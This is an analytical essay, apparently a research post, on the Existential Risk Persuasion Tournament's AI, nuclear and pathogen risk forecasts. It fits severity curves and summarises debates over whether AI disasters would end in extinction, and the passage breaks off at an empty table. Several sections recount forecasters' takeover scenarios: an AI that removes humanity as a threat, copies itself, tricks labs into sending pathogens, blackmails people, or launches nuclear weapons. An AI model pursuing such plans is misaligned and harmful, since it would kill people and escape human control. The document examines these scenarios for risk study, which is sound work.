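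Most teams expected technology to make dangerous pathogens easier to create, and several forecasters thought defending against them would be harder than making them. Forecasters disagreed about how hard it would be to make a pathogen both highly lethal and easily transmitted. Many also doubted that a government would want a weapon it could not target, though that limitation would not matter to a group that wanted to kill everyone.

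To cause extinction, a disease must also reach people who have little contact with anyone else. One team, discussing AI, wrote that "it only takes a single uncontacted tribe" that isolates itself for humanity to survive even the most extreme bioweapon. A virus cannot seek out such a tribe, but some forecasters imagined an AI that would deliberately remove humanity as a threat or use up the resources people need to live.

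The ratio for engineered pathogens is nevertheless unreliable. According to Williams, the superforecasters' median for extinction from engineered pathogens fell by an order of magnitude between the two surveys, while their median for catastrophe stayed within the same order of magnitude. So their ratio before the tournament was probably much lower than 80, and may have been close to their ratio for AI. The experts' extinction forecast rose slightly. Both patterns hold among the people who completed both surveys, so they are not due to participants dropping out.

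For natural disasters other than disease, the superforecasters' medians amount to one catastrophe in about 156,000 years and one extinction in about 1.8 million years, if the risk is constant. These rates are consistent with *Homo sapiens* having survived for roughly 300,000 years. The forecasts also imply that a natural catastrophe is more likely to end in extinction than a nuclear one. One possible reason is that a large enough asteroid could overwhelm any refuge, while a war can use only the weapons that exist.

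### The ratio also falls for nuclear weapons

The superforecasters' ratio for AI fell from 100 for 2030 to 5.6 for 2100, and their ratio for nuclear war also fell steeply, from 500 for 2030 to 183 for 2050 and 54 for 2100. One possible explanation for the fall in the AI ratio is that they expected AI to become much more capable, but that doesn't obviously explain the fall in the nuclear ratio. Subtracting the medians to separate the periods gives a 0.2% chance that a nuclear catastrophe before 2030 would cause extinction, 0.7% for 2030–2050 and 2.9% for 2050–2100.

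Growing arsenals do not explain this well. The 31 superforecasters who forecast the world's stock of nuclear warheads expected it to rise only from 12,700 in 2024 to 13,500 in 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's results. Superforecasters may have expected more destructive weapons later in the century, or allowed for survivors of an earlier war dying slowly. They may also have chosen extremely low figures for 2030 because extinction so soon seemed absurd, without working out what a war would do. If they treated AI in the same way, part of the fall in its ratio is unrelated to beliefs about AI's future abilities.

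The superforecasters' ratio for other natural disasters instead rose from 6.5 for 2030 to 11 for 2050 and 12 for 2100, so the superforecasters were not automatically lowering the ratio for later dates. A fairly steady ratio makes sense here because asteroids and volcanoes are not expected to become more dangerous over the century.

### Why the causes do not add up to the total

The superforecasters' medians for the five separate causes add up to about 8% for catastrophe and 0.47% for extinction. Their medians for catastrophe and extinction from any cause were 9.05% and 1%. The five causes therefore account for less than half of the total extinction forecast.

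Participants may have included dangers in the total that the separate questions did not cover, but the shortfall could also come from the use of medians. If three people each give a 1% chance of extinction from a different cause and zero from the other two, the median for each cause is zero, even though all three put the total risk at 1%. Overlap between the causes cannot explain the shortfall, because counting one disaster under two headings would make the sum larger than the total.

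The two groups disagreed less about the total chance of catastrophe than about the total chance of extinction. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that experts were about twice as concerned as superforecasters about catastrophe and six times as concerned about extinction. The superforecasters' all-cause medians imply that 11% of catastrophes would be extinctions, compared with 30% for the experts' medians.

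### Counting deaths or preventing extinction

The reversal matters to anyone deciding whether to prioritize nuclear or AI risk. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* converts the superforecasters' medians for 2100 into expected deaths, the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. It is a personal post, and its writer had not checked the calculations. If every catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of humanity, nuclear catastrophes account for 41 million expected deaths and AI catastrophes for 22 million. For extinction, the figures are 8 million for nuclear weapons and 39 million for AI.

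Someone who wants to count all expected deaths needs to combine these figures without counting extinctions twice. If *N* is the world population and *s* is the average share of people killed in a catastrophe that leaves survivors, then

expected deaths = *N* × [*s* × (P(catastrophe) − P(extinction)) + P(extinction)]

The post's figures correspond to a population of about 10.4 billion in 2100. With *s* at its minimum of 10%, the formula gives 57 million expected deaths from AI and 48 million from nuclear weapons. With *s* at 30%, it gives 94 million from AI and 130 million from nuclear weapons. The two totals are equal when *s* is about 14%.

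Ranking the hazards by expected deaths would therefore usually put nuclear weapons first, unless catastrophes with survivors tend to kill only slightly more people than the threshold. This assumes that *s* is the same for both hazards. If nuclear catastrophes with survivors killed 30% of people on average, AI catastrophes with survivors would have to kill about 50% for the expected deaths to be equal. For disasters before 2050, expected deaths from nuclear weapons are nearly twice those from AI even when *s* is 10%.

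Someone who cares most about extinction, perhaps because it would also prevent future generations from existing, would rank AI as the greatest risk. In the superforecasters' median forecasts, extinction by 2100 is five times as likely from AI as from nuclear weapons and 38 times as likely from AI as from engineered pathogens. The experts' medians for 2100 rank AI first for both catastrophe and extinction.

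Neither ranking settles where money should go, because one risk may be much cheaper to reduce than another.

### How participants divided money and researchers

In surveys before and after the tournament, the Institute asked participants to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, then the time of 100 new researchers, and also $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything to prevent catastrophes. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share in all but one case. The exception was the superforecasters' division of the $50 billion after the tournament, in which nuclear risk received the largest share and AI the second largest.

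Hadshar suggests that participants thought work on AI risk was underfunded, so an extra dollar or researcher would do more good there than in nuclear risk, even if nuclear risk deserved more money overall. The spending estimates in *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* make this plausible. Toby Ord estimated that the world spent $10 million to $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020, while the United States alone spent $5.2 billion on reducing nuclear threats in 2008.

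The wording of the questions may also have affected the answers. The $10,000 was for "X-risk avoidance" (existential risk), while the $50 billion was for "catastrophic risk avoidance". Superforecasters who followed the wording would have favoured AI for the $10,000 and nuclear risk for the $50 billion, as the group did after the tournament. The experts, whose medians for 2100 had AI ahead on both catastrophe and extinction, gave AI the largest share each time. But before the tournament the superforecasters had also put AI first for the $50 billion, so the wording cannot be the whole explanation.

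## What two thresholds reveal about the distribution of severity

Expected deaths from AI depend on how many people die in a catastrophe that falls short of extinction. The tournament had no question about that number, which could be anywhere from a tenth of humanity to nearly everyone.

A severity distribution would fill in the range between the two thresholds by giving, for each share of humanity *x*, the probability S(*x*) that AI kills at least that share by 2100. S(*x*) can't increase as *x* rises, because any disaster that kills half of humanity also kills a tenth. The superforecasters' medians put S(*x*) at 2.13% for a tenth of humanity and 0.38% for the extinction threshold, which is 99.99994% of 8 billion people.

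The two forecasts don't determine how severity is distributed between those points. The chance that AI kills more than half of humanity could be as low as 0.38%, if no catastrophe short of extinction kills that many people, or as high as 2.13%, if all of them do.

### Three curves through the same two points

Researchers often describe the size of disasters with a power law, in which multiplying the size by some factor always divides the probability by the same amount. For deaths from AI, the formula would be

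S(*x*) = 2.13% × (*x* / 10%)^−α

Extinction means ten times as many deaths as the smallest catastrophe, so 10^−α must equal 0.38 divided by 2.13, which makes α about 0.75. Half of humanity is five times the catastrophe threshold, and 5^−0.75 is 0.30, so the chance that AI kills more than half of humanity is then 30% of 2.13%, or 0.64%.

The power law could instead apply to the number of people left alive, *L*:

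P(at most *L* survivors) = 2.13% × (*L* / 7.2 billion)^β

If the probability that AI leaves fewer than N people alive is proportional to N^β, the superforecasters' median forecasts determine β. They gave 2.13% for catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dying) and 0.38% for extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors), which makes β about 0.12 for a population of 8 billion. The formula then gives a 2.0% probability of fewer than 4 billion survivors, so it implies that nearly every catastrophe kills more than half of humanity.

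A third possibility is a mixture of two kinds of disaster, with a 1.75% chance that AI kills between a tenth and a half of humanity and a 0.38% chance that it kills everyone. The chance that AI kills more than half is then just 0.38%.

| AI kills more than | People left | Power law in deaths | Power law in survivors | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 billion | 2.13% | 2.13% | 2.13% |
| 25% | 6 billion | 1.07% | 2.08% | 0.38–2.13% |
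| 50% | 4 billion | 0.64% | 1.98% | 0.38% |
| 95% | 400 million | 0.39% | 1.50% | 0.38% |
| 99.9% | 8 million | 0.38% | 0.93% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | under 5,000 | 0.38% | 0.38% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' medians, 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, also fit more than one distribution of severity. The chance that AI kills more than half of humanity is 4.6% under a power law in deaths with an exponent of 0.60, 11.3% under a power law in survivors, and 3% under the mixture.

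So we can infer little from a group's ratio of catastrophe to extinction probabilities about how bad its members expect a typical AI catastrophe to be. For the superforecasters, the survivors curve and the mixture both give an 18% chance that an AI catastrophe is an extinction. But 70% of AI catastrophes kill more than 95% of humanity under the survivors curve, while 82% kill half or fewer under the mixture.

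The choice of curve also changes the comparison with nuclear war. With a population of 10.4 billion, the power law in deaths gives about 91 million expected deaths from AI, and the power law in survivors gives 200 million. A power law in deaths fitted to the superforecasters' nuclear medians gives about 88 million, almost the same as the AI figure for that type of curve. The two are this close because the average catastrophe with survivors kills 28% of humanity on the AI curve and 20% on the nuclear one. The earlier calculation, which usually ranked nuclear weapons first, assumed the same share for both.

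### Counting deaths or counting survivors

The two power laws give such different results because the size of the gap between the catastrophe and extinction thresholds depends on whether one counts deaths or survivors. From the first threshold to the second, deaths rise tenfold, from 800 million to 8 billion, while the number of survivors falls by a factor of 1.44 million, from 7.2 billion to 5,000.

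Between the catastrophe and extinction thresholds, the death toll doubles a little over three times, while the number of survivors halves about twenty times. By the time half of humanity has died, the number of survivors has halved less than once since the first threshold, so the survivors curve has hardly dropped.

On the deaths curve, a disaster that has reached any given size has a 60% chance of doubling its death toll, as long as enough people are left for that to be possible. On the survivors curve, it has a 92% chance of halving the remaining population again, whether billions of people are left or 10,000. For the experts, the figures are 66% and 93%.

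Whether it is more natural to count deaths or survivors depends on what makes a larger disaster harder to cause. If the difficulty is making something powerful enough, such as a sufficiently lethal pathogen, killing the last million people may add little to it. If the difficulty is reaching people who live far apart and have little contact with others, the last million could be harder to kill than the first billion. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* considers a disaster that kills 99.99% of people, and judges it fairly unlikely to lead directly to extinction. About 800,000 people would be left, 160 times the tournament's threshold for extinction. Such a disaster would kill practically as many people as extinction would, but the number of survivors would still have to halve more than seven times to fall below the threshold.

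### Heavy tails and two peaks

In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large events are rare, but much less rare than on a bell curve. A power law in deaths is one example. A power law would fit if AI disasters came in all sizes and the processes that make small ones grow could also make large ones grow. Someone might believe this if they expected AI to do most of its damage through wars, epidemics or food supply failures, which can stop at many different points.

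In a two-peaked distribution, the outcomes in the middle are unlikely, because people either contain the disaster at some limited size or fail to and it kills nearly everyone. Forecasters might expect this shape if they believe there is a point of no return, for example when an AI gains enough power that nobody can stop it. They might also expect it if they believe that limited and total disasters have different causes, for example that accidents with narrow systems cause the limited ones and an AI that sets out to eliminate humanity causes the total ones.

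Under the survivors curve, most AI catastrophes kill nearly everyone, but a few people usually survive. A forecaster might expect this if they thought that an AI able to kill a tenth of humanity could kill nearly all of it, but doubted that it could find the most isolated groups or would bother to pursue them.

A heavy tail and two peaks are less different than they sound, because a process with no point of no return can still produce a second peak at extinction. A disaster strong enough to kill 20 billion people can kill only the 8 billion who exist, so all the probability that a power law would give to larger death tolls goes to extinction. On the superforecasters' deaths curve, extinctions make up 60% of the disasters that kill more than half of humanity and 96% of those that kill more than 95%.

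Smaller disasters are a better way to distinguish a power law from a two-peaked distribution. If the superforecasters' power law in deaths held down to a million deaths, it would imply about three AI disasters of at least that size by 2100, so the world would probably get some warning before a catastrophe. A two-peaked distribution does not imply this, because total disasters need not have smaller versions.

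### Deaths in past wars and epidemics

History offers some evidence on tails, though none of it concerns AI. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The 51 with at least 7,061 battle deaths fit a power law. The published exponent, 1.53, is for the probability of a war of exactly a given size. The curves above use the probability of an event of at least a given size, for which the exponent is one lower, or 0.53.

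*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) uses 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people, and its estimate corresponds to an exponent of about 0.62. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) reports 0.71 for epidemics between 1600 and 1945. It measures the share of the world population killed per year rather than total deaths, partly because total deaths can't exceed the population.

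The exponents fitted to the AI forecasts, 0.75 for the superforecasters and 0.60 for the experts, are similar to these. But this doesn't show that the forecasters extrapolated from history, because the superforecasters didn't do so for wars and diseases. Their medians correspond to an exponent of 1.7 for nuclear weapons and 2.7 for natural pathogens.

Extending Clauset's curve for wars far beyond the data gives roughly a 6% chance of a war with 800 million battle deaths by 2100, and a little under 2% for one with 8 billion. The superforecasters gave nuclear catastrophe a 4% chance, not far from the extrapolation, but they gave nuclear extinction 0.074%, about 25 times lower than the extrapolation. They seem to have expected the probability to drop steeply between catastrophe and extinction for nuclear war, and much less for AI.

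The historical exponents are uncertain. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed earlier epidemic data and found that a power law was possible, but that distributions without a fat tail could fit equally well. One standard error either way in Cirillo and Taleb's estimate gives exponents from about 0.47 to 0.91. The largest war in Clauset's data, the Second World War, had 16.6 million battle deaths, so the curve has not been tested near the tournament's catastrophe threshold, which is 48 times that number.

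### How the curve ends

Even a reliable exponent would not be enough to determine how often a catastrophe becomes an extinction. That depends on the shape of the curve as deaths approach the whole population, and no past disaster has killed close to that many people.

The economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, compares two possibilities. Suppose a disaster has a strength *S*, measured as the number of people it would kill if there were no limit, and the population is *T*. With a hard cutoff, deaths equal *S* or *T*, whichever is smaller. (The paper's formula has "max" where it needs "min".) Everyone is about equally vulnerable, so a disaster that is slightly too strong leaves nobody. With a soft cutoff, the number of deaths *D* follows

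1/*D* = 1/*S* + 1/*T*

In Hanson's model, a disaster with a strength equal to the population kills only half of it. A disaster must be about a million times stronger than that to leave just one person in a million alive. Hanson models disasters this way because people differ in their resistance, which can come from distance, stored food, health or military protection.

In Hanson's example, based on war deaths, the hard cutoff gives about a one in a thousand chance each year that a war kills everyone. The soft cutoff gives a one in 500,000 chance that a war leaves fewer than 100 people, the number Hanson assumes humanity needs to survive.

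To handle the limit, Cirillo and Taleb instead convert deaths to a logarithmic scale on which the death of the entire population lies at infinity, and fit the power law to the converted values. Each equal step up this scale corresponds to the death of about the same fraction of the remaining people. They point out that a tail with a distant limit and one with no limit look the same in practically any historical sample.

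The table applies all three treatments to the tournament's thresholds, with the same exponent of 0.62.

| Treatment of the limit | Strength needed to leave 5,000 people, as a multiple of the population | Chance that a catastrophe is an extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cutoff | 1 | 24% |
| Logarithmic scale | 14 | 5% |
| Soft cutoff | 1.6 million | 0.004% |

The AI medians, at 18% and 25%, are close to the hard cutoff. With the soft cutoff, the superforecasters' forecasts would require an exponent of about 0.10, while the lowest in Hanson's list of disasters is 0.26, for deaths from whooping cough and measles. Anyone who accepts the tournament's medians and thinks AI disasters have a tail like those of wars and epidemics must therefore believe that isolation would protect people much less from AI than Hanson's soft cutoff implies.

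### Whether the pattern carries over to AI

In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) used yearly battle deaths from conflicts between 1946 and 2008 to test three explanations for why wars have heavy tails: large wars might start with intense fighting, last unusually long, or escalate. They found that escalation was the main cause. In each further year of fighting, a conflict had about a 10% chance of becoming roughly twice as deadly and a 1% chance of becoming ten or more times as deadly. Decreases were about as likely as increases.

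Repeated multiplication of this kind spreads the final death tolls over several orders of magnitude. When Clauset and colleagues simulated wars between states without escalation, they got too few large ones. The even odds did not hold for civil wars with more than about 500 battle deaths a year, which tended to become less deadly, perhaps because the fighters ran short of recruits or money, or grew tired of the war. Large wars between states showed no such tendency.

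If an AI system starts a war by mistake, the war could follow this pattern, because people would still be doing the fighting. There is less reason to expect the pattern if an AI deliberately kills people. Escalation in the model is random from year to year, but an AI with a plan might wait until it could succeed, or stop once nobody could interfere with it. It also might not tire of fighting or need recruits. Its death toll would depend mainly on its aims and abilities, and the record of human wars provides little information about either.

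The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt argues for learning from history anyway in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. AI can copy itself, as a pathogen can, and adapt quickly to new data. AI systems may also coordinate and seek power, as organised groups of people do. These are good reasons to count AI among the possible causes of mass death, but they don't determine an exponent, and a combination of traits that no earlier cause had could just as well produce a new kind of distribution.

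Heavy tails can also be derived theoretically, without drawing on war or disease. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models an AI system that changes abruptly when some underlying quantity crosses a threshold. Random fluctuations near the threshold can produce a heavy-tailed distribution of damage. But Perrier cautions that knowing how a system's parameters vary is not enough to determine how catastrophic outcomes are distributed. The model shows that a heavy tail is possible for AI, but not how likely a death toll of any particular size is.

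### An intermediate point from Metaculus

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has asked about a 95% fall in population, a threshold between the tournament's two. Hadshar cites its forecasts for 2100 as 3.99% for an AI failure that reduces the population by more than 10%, and 1.9% for one that reduces it by more than 95%. According to *some global catastrophic risk estimates*, by the creator of these questions, the 10% fall has to happen within five years, as in the tournament, but the 95% fall can take up to 25.

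That post has figures for June 2022 and September 2023. A more recent estimate requires multiplying three forecasts by Metaculus users. They gave 35% to *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, a question by Tamay (2018). In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, they gave a 25% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, would be due to AI. On another question in the series, from 2019, they gave a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by 95% or more. The first two multiply to 8.75% for an AI catastrophe, and all three to 2.6% for one that reduces the population by 95% or more.

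| Metaculus forecasts for AI by 2100 | Fall of 10% | Fall of 95% | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 3.06% | 1.56% | 51% |
| Cited by the Institute in 2023 | 3.99% | 1.9% | 48% |
| September 2023 | 6.16% | 3.39% | 55% |
| Most recent | 8.75% | 2.6% | 30% |

On the superforecasters' curves, this share would be 19% for the power law in deaths, 18% for the mixture and 70% for the power law in survivors. The Metaculus forecasts from 2022 and 2023 are about midway between the lowest and highest of these figures, and the most recent one is nearer the lowest.

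The drop from 55% to 30% may not reflect a change of opinion. The figures for June 2022 and September 2023 give more weight to forecasters with good track records, while the most recent figures are ordinary community forecasts. The three recent questions also had different numbers of forecasters (398, 468 and 309), and a commenter on the post warned that forecasts on related Metaculus questions can be inconsistent because different people answer each one.

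The Metaculus midpoint can't be used to choose between curves for the superforecasters, because Metaculus users may have thought total disasters more likely than the superforecasters did. The Metaculus users' two forecasts, 3.99% and 1.9%, leave a similar gap beyond 95% deaths. Extending them with a power law in deaths would put AI extinction at about 1.9%, while a power law in survivors would put it at 0.1%.

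Metaculus's question about human extinction by 2100 may not reliably supply the missing point, because forecasters may have an incentive to answer too low. One user joked there that the best strategy is to give the lowest possible probability, since nobody will be around to care about the score if humanity dies out. One commenter on the post thought forecasters took such remarks seriously. Another replied that almost no current user will be alive in 2100 to enjoy the points anyway, so even a slight concern for accuracy should outweigh the incentive.

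An older survey comes closest to a distribution with two peaks. Hadshar lists estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of a 5% chance that a superintelligent AI kills a billion people by 2100 and a 5% chance that it causes extinction. Taken at face value, those figures imply no chance of a disaster that kills a billion people without causing extinction.

### Questions that would separate the curves

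The most useful extra threshold would be the death of half of humanity. For the superforecasters, an answer near 2% would favour the power law in survivors, and an answer below 1% would count against it. A 99% threshold would provide a second check, because the power law in survivors gives 1.2% there and the other two curves give 0.38%. Asking for the chance that fewer than 80 million people remain would be clearer, since 99% and 99.99% look alike but differ a hundredfold in survivors.

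The power law in deaths is harder to distinguish from the mixture. At the threshold of half of humanity dying, their predictions are 0.64% and 0.38%, a gap of 0.26 percentage points. Leaving ten people out of the sample moved the superforecasters' extinction median by more than half that much. To tell the two apart, researchers would need each forecaster's answers at every threshold, so they could fit a curve to each person's answers instead of to the medians.

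A forecast at a lower threshold would also help distinguish between the two power laws. The power law in deaths fitted to the superforecasters' forecasts gives a 12% probability of a disaster that kills at least 1% of humanity by 2100, while the power law in survivors gives 2.2%. The tournament already used a 1% threshold for pathogens.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected such answers in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 272 experts to spread their probability for each of 24 AI risks over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. The experts saw one another's reasoning and could revise their answers over three rounds. For harm from dangerous AI capabilities over the five years to late 2030, they gave the catastrophic level an average probability of 21.5%, assuming no new safeguards.

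That top level starts at one million deaths, so it ranges from disasters smaller than many wars to extinction. It also includes financial losses above $100 billion and harms such as the collapse of democracy, which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge may not be equivalent to a million deaths. To show how severity is distributed, a new version would have to count only deaths and divide the top level at 1%, 10%, 50% and 99% of humanity, with a final category for fewer than 5,000 survivors.

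## Would an AI that kills a tenth of humanity kill everyone?

An AI disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity will kill everyone unless something stops it first. In the team summaries that Hadshar collected, forecasters who thought extinction unlikely often pointed to people in remote places as possible survivors. One team called the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people perhaps the most common argument against AI extinction.

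The argument is that killing the last few million people is much harder than killing the first few billion, because many of them live far from everyone else. They would be no threat to an AI, so it would have no reason to hunt them down. Meanwhile, the rest of humanity would be fighting back. An AI could therefore kill billions of people and still leave far more than 5,000 alive.

The tournament teams replied only briefly to these claims, but a later project set out both sides more fully. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 22 people together for eight weeks of debate, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put AI extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers worried about it. The write-up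 uses pseudonyms for all of them.

### Reaching the last survivors

One tournament team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and that there are about ten thousand "uncontacted people", who do not depend on the wider civilisation. The first group is 400 times the tournament's threshold for extinction and the second is twice that threshold. Another team thought that nuclear weapons or pathogens could kill most people by striking cities, but that the remaining isolated groups would become harder and harder to eliminate. A third team concluded that finding enough of the survivors would take so many resources that an AI would do it only if it were explicitly trying to cause extinction.

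Claire, a sceptic in the later project, cited Iqaluit, the capital of Canada's Nunavut territory. The city has nearly 10,000 people and can be reached only by air or sea. Ike, another sceptic, pointed out that more than seven million people in Papua New Guinea, about three quarters of the population, live by subsistence in rural areas. Ike also thought that an attack would not kill everyone at once, so people elsewhere would have time to isolate themselves.

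The gap between the catastrophe and extinction forecasts comes from the claim that each further death is harder to cause, which depends on whether the same people keep escaping. Some members of one tournament team also used the logistics of mass killing as an argument against a catastrophe, but that difficulty alone would lower both probabilities without creating a gap between them.

If an AI had several weapons that each killed 99% of the people still alive, wherever they lived, three of them would reduce a population of 8 billion to 8,000, and four would reduce it to 80. But if 10,000 people were beyond the reach of every weapon, no number of weapons would cause extinction. Ume, one of the worried participants, expected a superintelligent AI to use many methods at once, including ones that no human could think of. That would help the AI reach everyone only if the methods had different weaknesses,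 so that some could kill people whom others missed.

Pascal, also in the worried group, questioned whether anyone would still be out of reach. Pascal suggested that an AI might first spend years speeding up economic growth, from 15% a year to more than 100%, and win enough public favour to shape how people live. By the time it could kill everyone, few people would live anywhere inaccessible, and the AI would know where those few were. The populations of the Sahara and Iqaluit would then be much weaker evidence about an attack in 2090 than about one in the near future.

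A tournament team replied more broadly that AGI could develop technologies nobody currently contemplates. Riley, from the worried group, thought that a very advanced civilisation could cause extinction with few resources, perhaps the equivalent of a small laboratory. The sceptic Gus answered that carrying out such an idea may be harder than having it, and that more computing power may not help much. One tournament team had the same doubt about lethal engineered proteins, arguing that even if an AGI designed them, someone would still have to make and spread enough to kill a tenth of humanity.

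It is reasonable to think an AI could use weapons that don't exist today, but we can't infer from this how likely such weapons are or whether they would arrive before 2100. The sceptics' case is therefore strongest if the AI acts soon after becoming dangerous, while the worried participants' case is strongest if it acts after a long period of technological growth.

### Whether an AI would bother

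One tournament team argued that an AGI would have no reason to exterminate people living tribal lives in places like Papua New Guinea, just as it would have no reason to exterminate the world's raccoons, because both pose little threat to it. Another team considered a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI that turns everything it can into paperclips. The team thought even this AI would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village for people to use as raw material. The villagers would also pose little threat to an AI that was trying to avoid being switched off.

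The sceptic Blake made a similar point about cockroaches. People kill them in their homes, but no society has tried to kill them all. A tournament team suggested that an AI might prefer to control humans rather than kill them, because they could be useful to it.

The worried participants instead compared humanity to large mammals, which died out on most continents after humans arrived. This did not require anyone to want them gone. Raccoons do well around people, so they are a poor guide to what happens to species in general. But the record of extinctions is also mixed, and one worried participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

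Vincent, another worried participant, expected an early AGI to see humanity as a threat and destroy human centres of power so that nobody could retaliate. The survivors' fate would then depend on the AI's other goals. His view partly supports the sceptics' point, because an AI could remove the threat by destroying armies, governments and computer factories, without hunting down people in remote places such as the Sahara.

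Riley argued most directly that a partial disaster would become a total one, because an AI misaligned enough to kill 60% of humanity would very likely not care whether it killed the rest. It might take their energy and materials, remove them as a minor annoyance, or kill them by building infrastructure. Xander, from the same group, added that Earth's resources would matter most at the start of the AI's expansion, before it could draw on other planets.

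An indifferent AI would have no reason to protect the last survivors, but also no reason to put much effort into pursuing them. Riley's argument is therefore strong if the AI's projects eventually cover the whole planet, but weak if they leave large areas alone.

Blake also asked why an immortal AI would hurry. It could sterilise people slowly, and the last of them might die long after 2100. A moderator replied that killing humans quickly could be rational, because the expansion of the universe puts more resources permanently out of reach every year and because humans might build a rival AI. The sceptic Flint thought the expansion was a reason to leave Earth quickly, since almost all resources are elsewhere. The danger of a rival AI is a better reason to act fast, but it doesn't apply to people in isolated villages, who have no advanced computers.

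### Dying from a side effect

An AI could kill everyone without hunting people down if it changed the conditions that everyone depends on. One tournament team imagined an AI removing oxygen from the air to stop corrosion. Another observed that computers run best at lower temperatures than people need, so an AI might cool the planet for its servers. A third imagined an AI converting all of Earth's matter into computing hardware. In the later project, Wesley, a worried participant, asked a sceptic to picture the arrival of a far more intelligent alien species that breathed carbon dioxide and found oxygen poisonous.

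Living in a remote place does not protect people from a change in the atmosphere. A person in the Sahara breathes the same air as a person in Cairo, and an isolated village is less likely than a rich city to build sealed shelters. Cooling would be less likely to kill everyone, because hot regions would stay habitable longest.

But such changes would require industry on an enormous scale. The atmosphere contains about 1,200 trillion tonnes of oxygen. Removing half of it in 50 years would mean removing 12 trillion tonnes a year, several hundred times what burning fossil fuels now consumes. An AI that could do this would already have controlled much of the world's industry for a long time. This route to extinction is therefore more plausible late in the century, or after it, than in the next few decades.

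One tournament team also suggested that several AGIs could fight over control of the future and wipe out humanity as a by-product. Isolated people might survive such a war if the AIs fought with ordinary weapons, but not if the fighting ruined the climate or the air.

### Whether people could stop it

One tournament team argued that an AI planning to kill everyone would first need chips, mines and robots, and that people would try to destroy these while it was gathering them. The United States has forces worldwide, including under the sea, and Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan also have powerful armed forces, any or all of which might join the fight. Another team noted that AI could also help the defence by making it easier to develop treatments for a new pathogen, although producing enough of them would take time.

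The worried group replied that a capable AI would avoid starting a war it could lose. Vincent, a member of that group, imagined a system superhuman at finding flaws in software but below human level at many other things. In his scenario, it could copy itself onto computers around the world, then use laboratories that take orders online or trick people into sending it dangerous pathogens. Quentin, also in the group, thought an AI would not need robots because it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it.

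Armed resistance is a weaker reason than remote communities for a wide gap between the catastrophe and extinction forecasts. If armed forces stop an AI before it has killed a tenth of humanity, they prevent the catastrophe as well as the extinction. They widen the gap only if they fail to prevent the catastrophe but stop the AI before it kills everyone. That could happen if the first attack revealed what the AI was doing. But armed forces depend on fuel, factories and communications, so they would probably be weaker after hundreds of millions of deaths.

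### Recent arguments for and against

In the *Scientific American* article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer (2025) takes a similar position to the tournament's sceptics. Vermeer notes that AI researchers regard extinction as plausible, but uses simple arithmetic to argue that it would not be easy to cause.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, instead give examples of how AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans. They present these as possibilities that people can work to avoid. The two positions are compatible, because something can be difficult but still possible. "Almost all" also covers many disasters that would not count as extinction in the tournament.

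The same difference in definitions affects the philosophical case for a high risk. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, examine the argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. They describe four ways in which humanity might survive:

- Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming powerful enough.
- Humanity bans the research.
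- The goals of powerful AI systems keep them from destroying humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems.

Cappelen and colleagues leave survival in remote places off their list of four protections because they count near-extinction as a failure to survive. They expect conflict between people and powerful AI because resources are scarce and humans will try to control the systems. Someone could agree with them, think all four protections will probably fail, and still give a low answer to the tournament's extinction question because remote communities might survive. That argument matters only once the other protections have failed.

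### Disasters that stop partway

The arguments so far mostly concern an AI that has taken over, but forecasters also counted disasters in which people do much of the harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the dangers into malicious use, races to deploy unsafe AI, failures within organisations, and rogue AI. The first three can kill many people even if no AI aims to keep killing.

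One tournament team described a scenario of this kind. A military programme with poor safety rules builds a computer virus that can take over control systems and launch nuclear weapons at a foreign government. After passing its test, the virus decides to prove itself in a real situation and launches the attack on 1 May, using International Workers' Day military parades as cover. The AI causes the war, but existing missiles and the retaliation cause the deaths. The virus has no plan for the survivors and no further weapons once the missiles are gone.

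Gus thought that an all-out nuclear war with today's weapons or an engineered virus would very probably kill 60% of humanity but was unlikely to kill 99.99%. A misaligned AI attempting a takeover, however, would still be there after its first attack and could try again with whatever resources it had captured.

Tournament forecasters disagreed about whether AI would control nuclear weapons. One saw no benefit in giving it access, because nuclear warfare involves delays that make faster decisions useless. Another team thought the armed forces would do so anyway, in the hope of responding more quickly to a suspected attack. Someone who agrees with the first view has reason to lower their catastrophe forecast by more than their extinction forecast, since a nuclear war caused by AI would usually leave survivors.

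Rosenberg and colleagues asked their participants about three routes to extinction separately. The medians for 2100 were as follows.

| Route to extinction | Worried group | Sceptics | Worried group's forecast as a multiple of the sceptics' |
|---|---|---|---|
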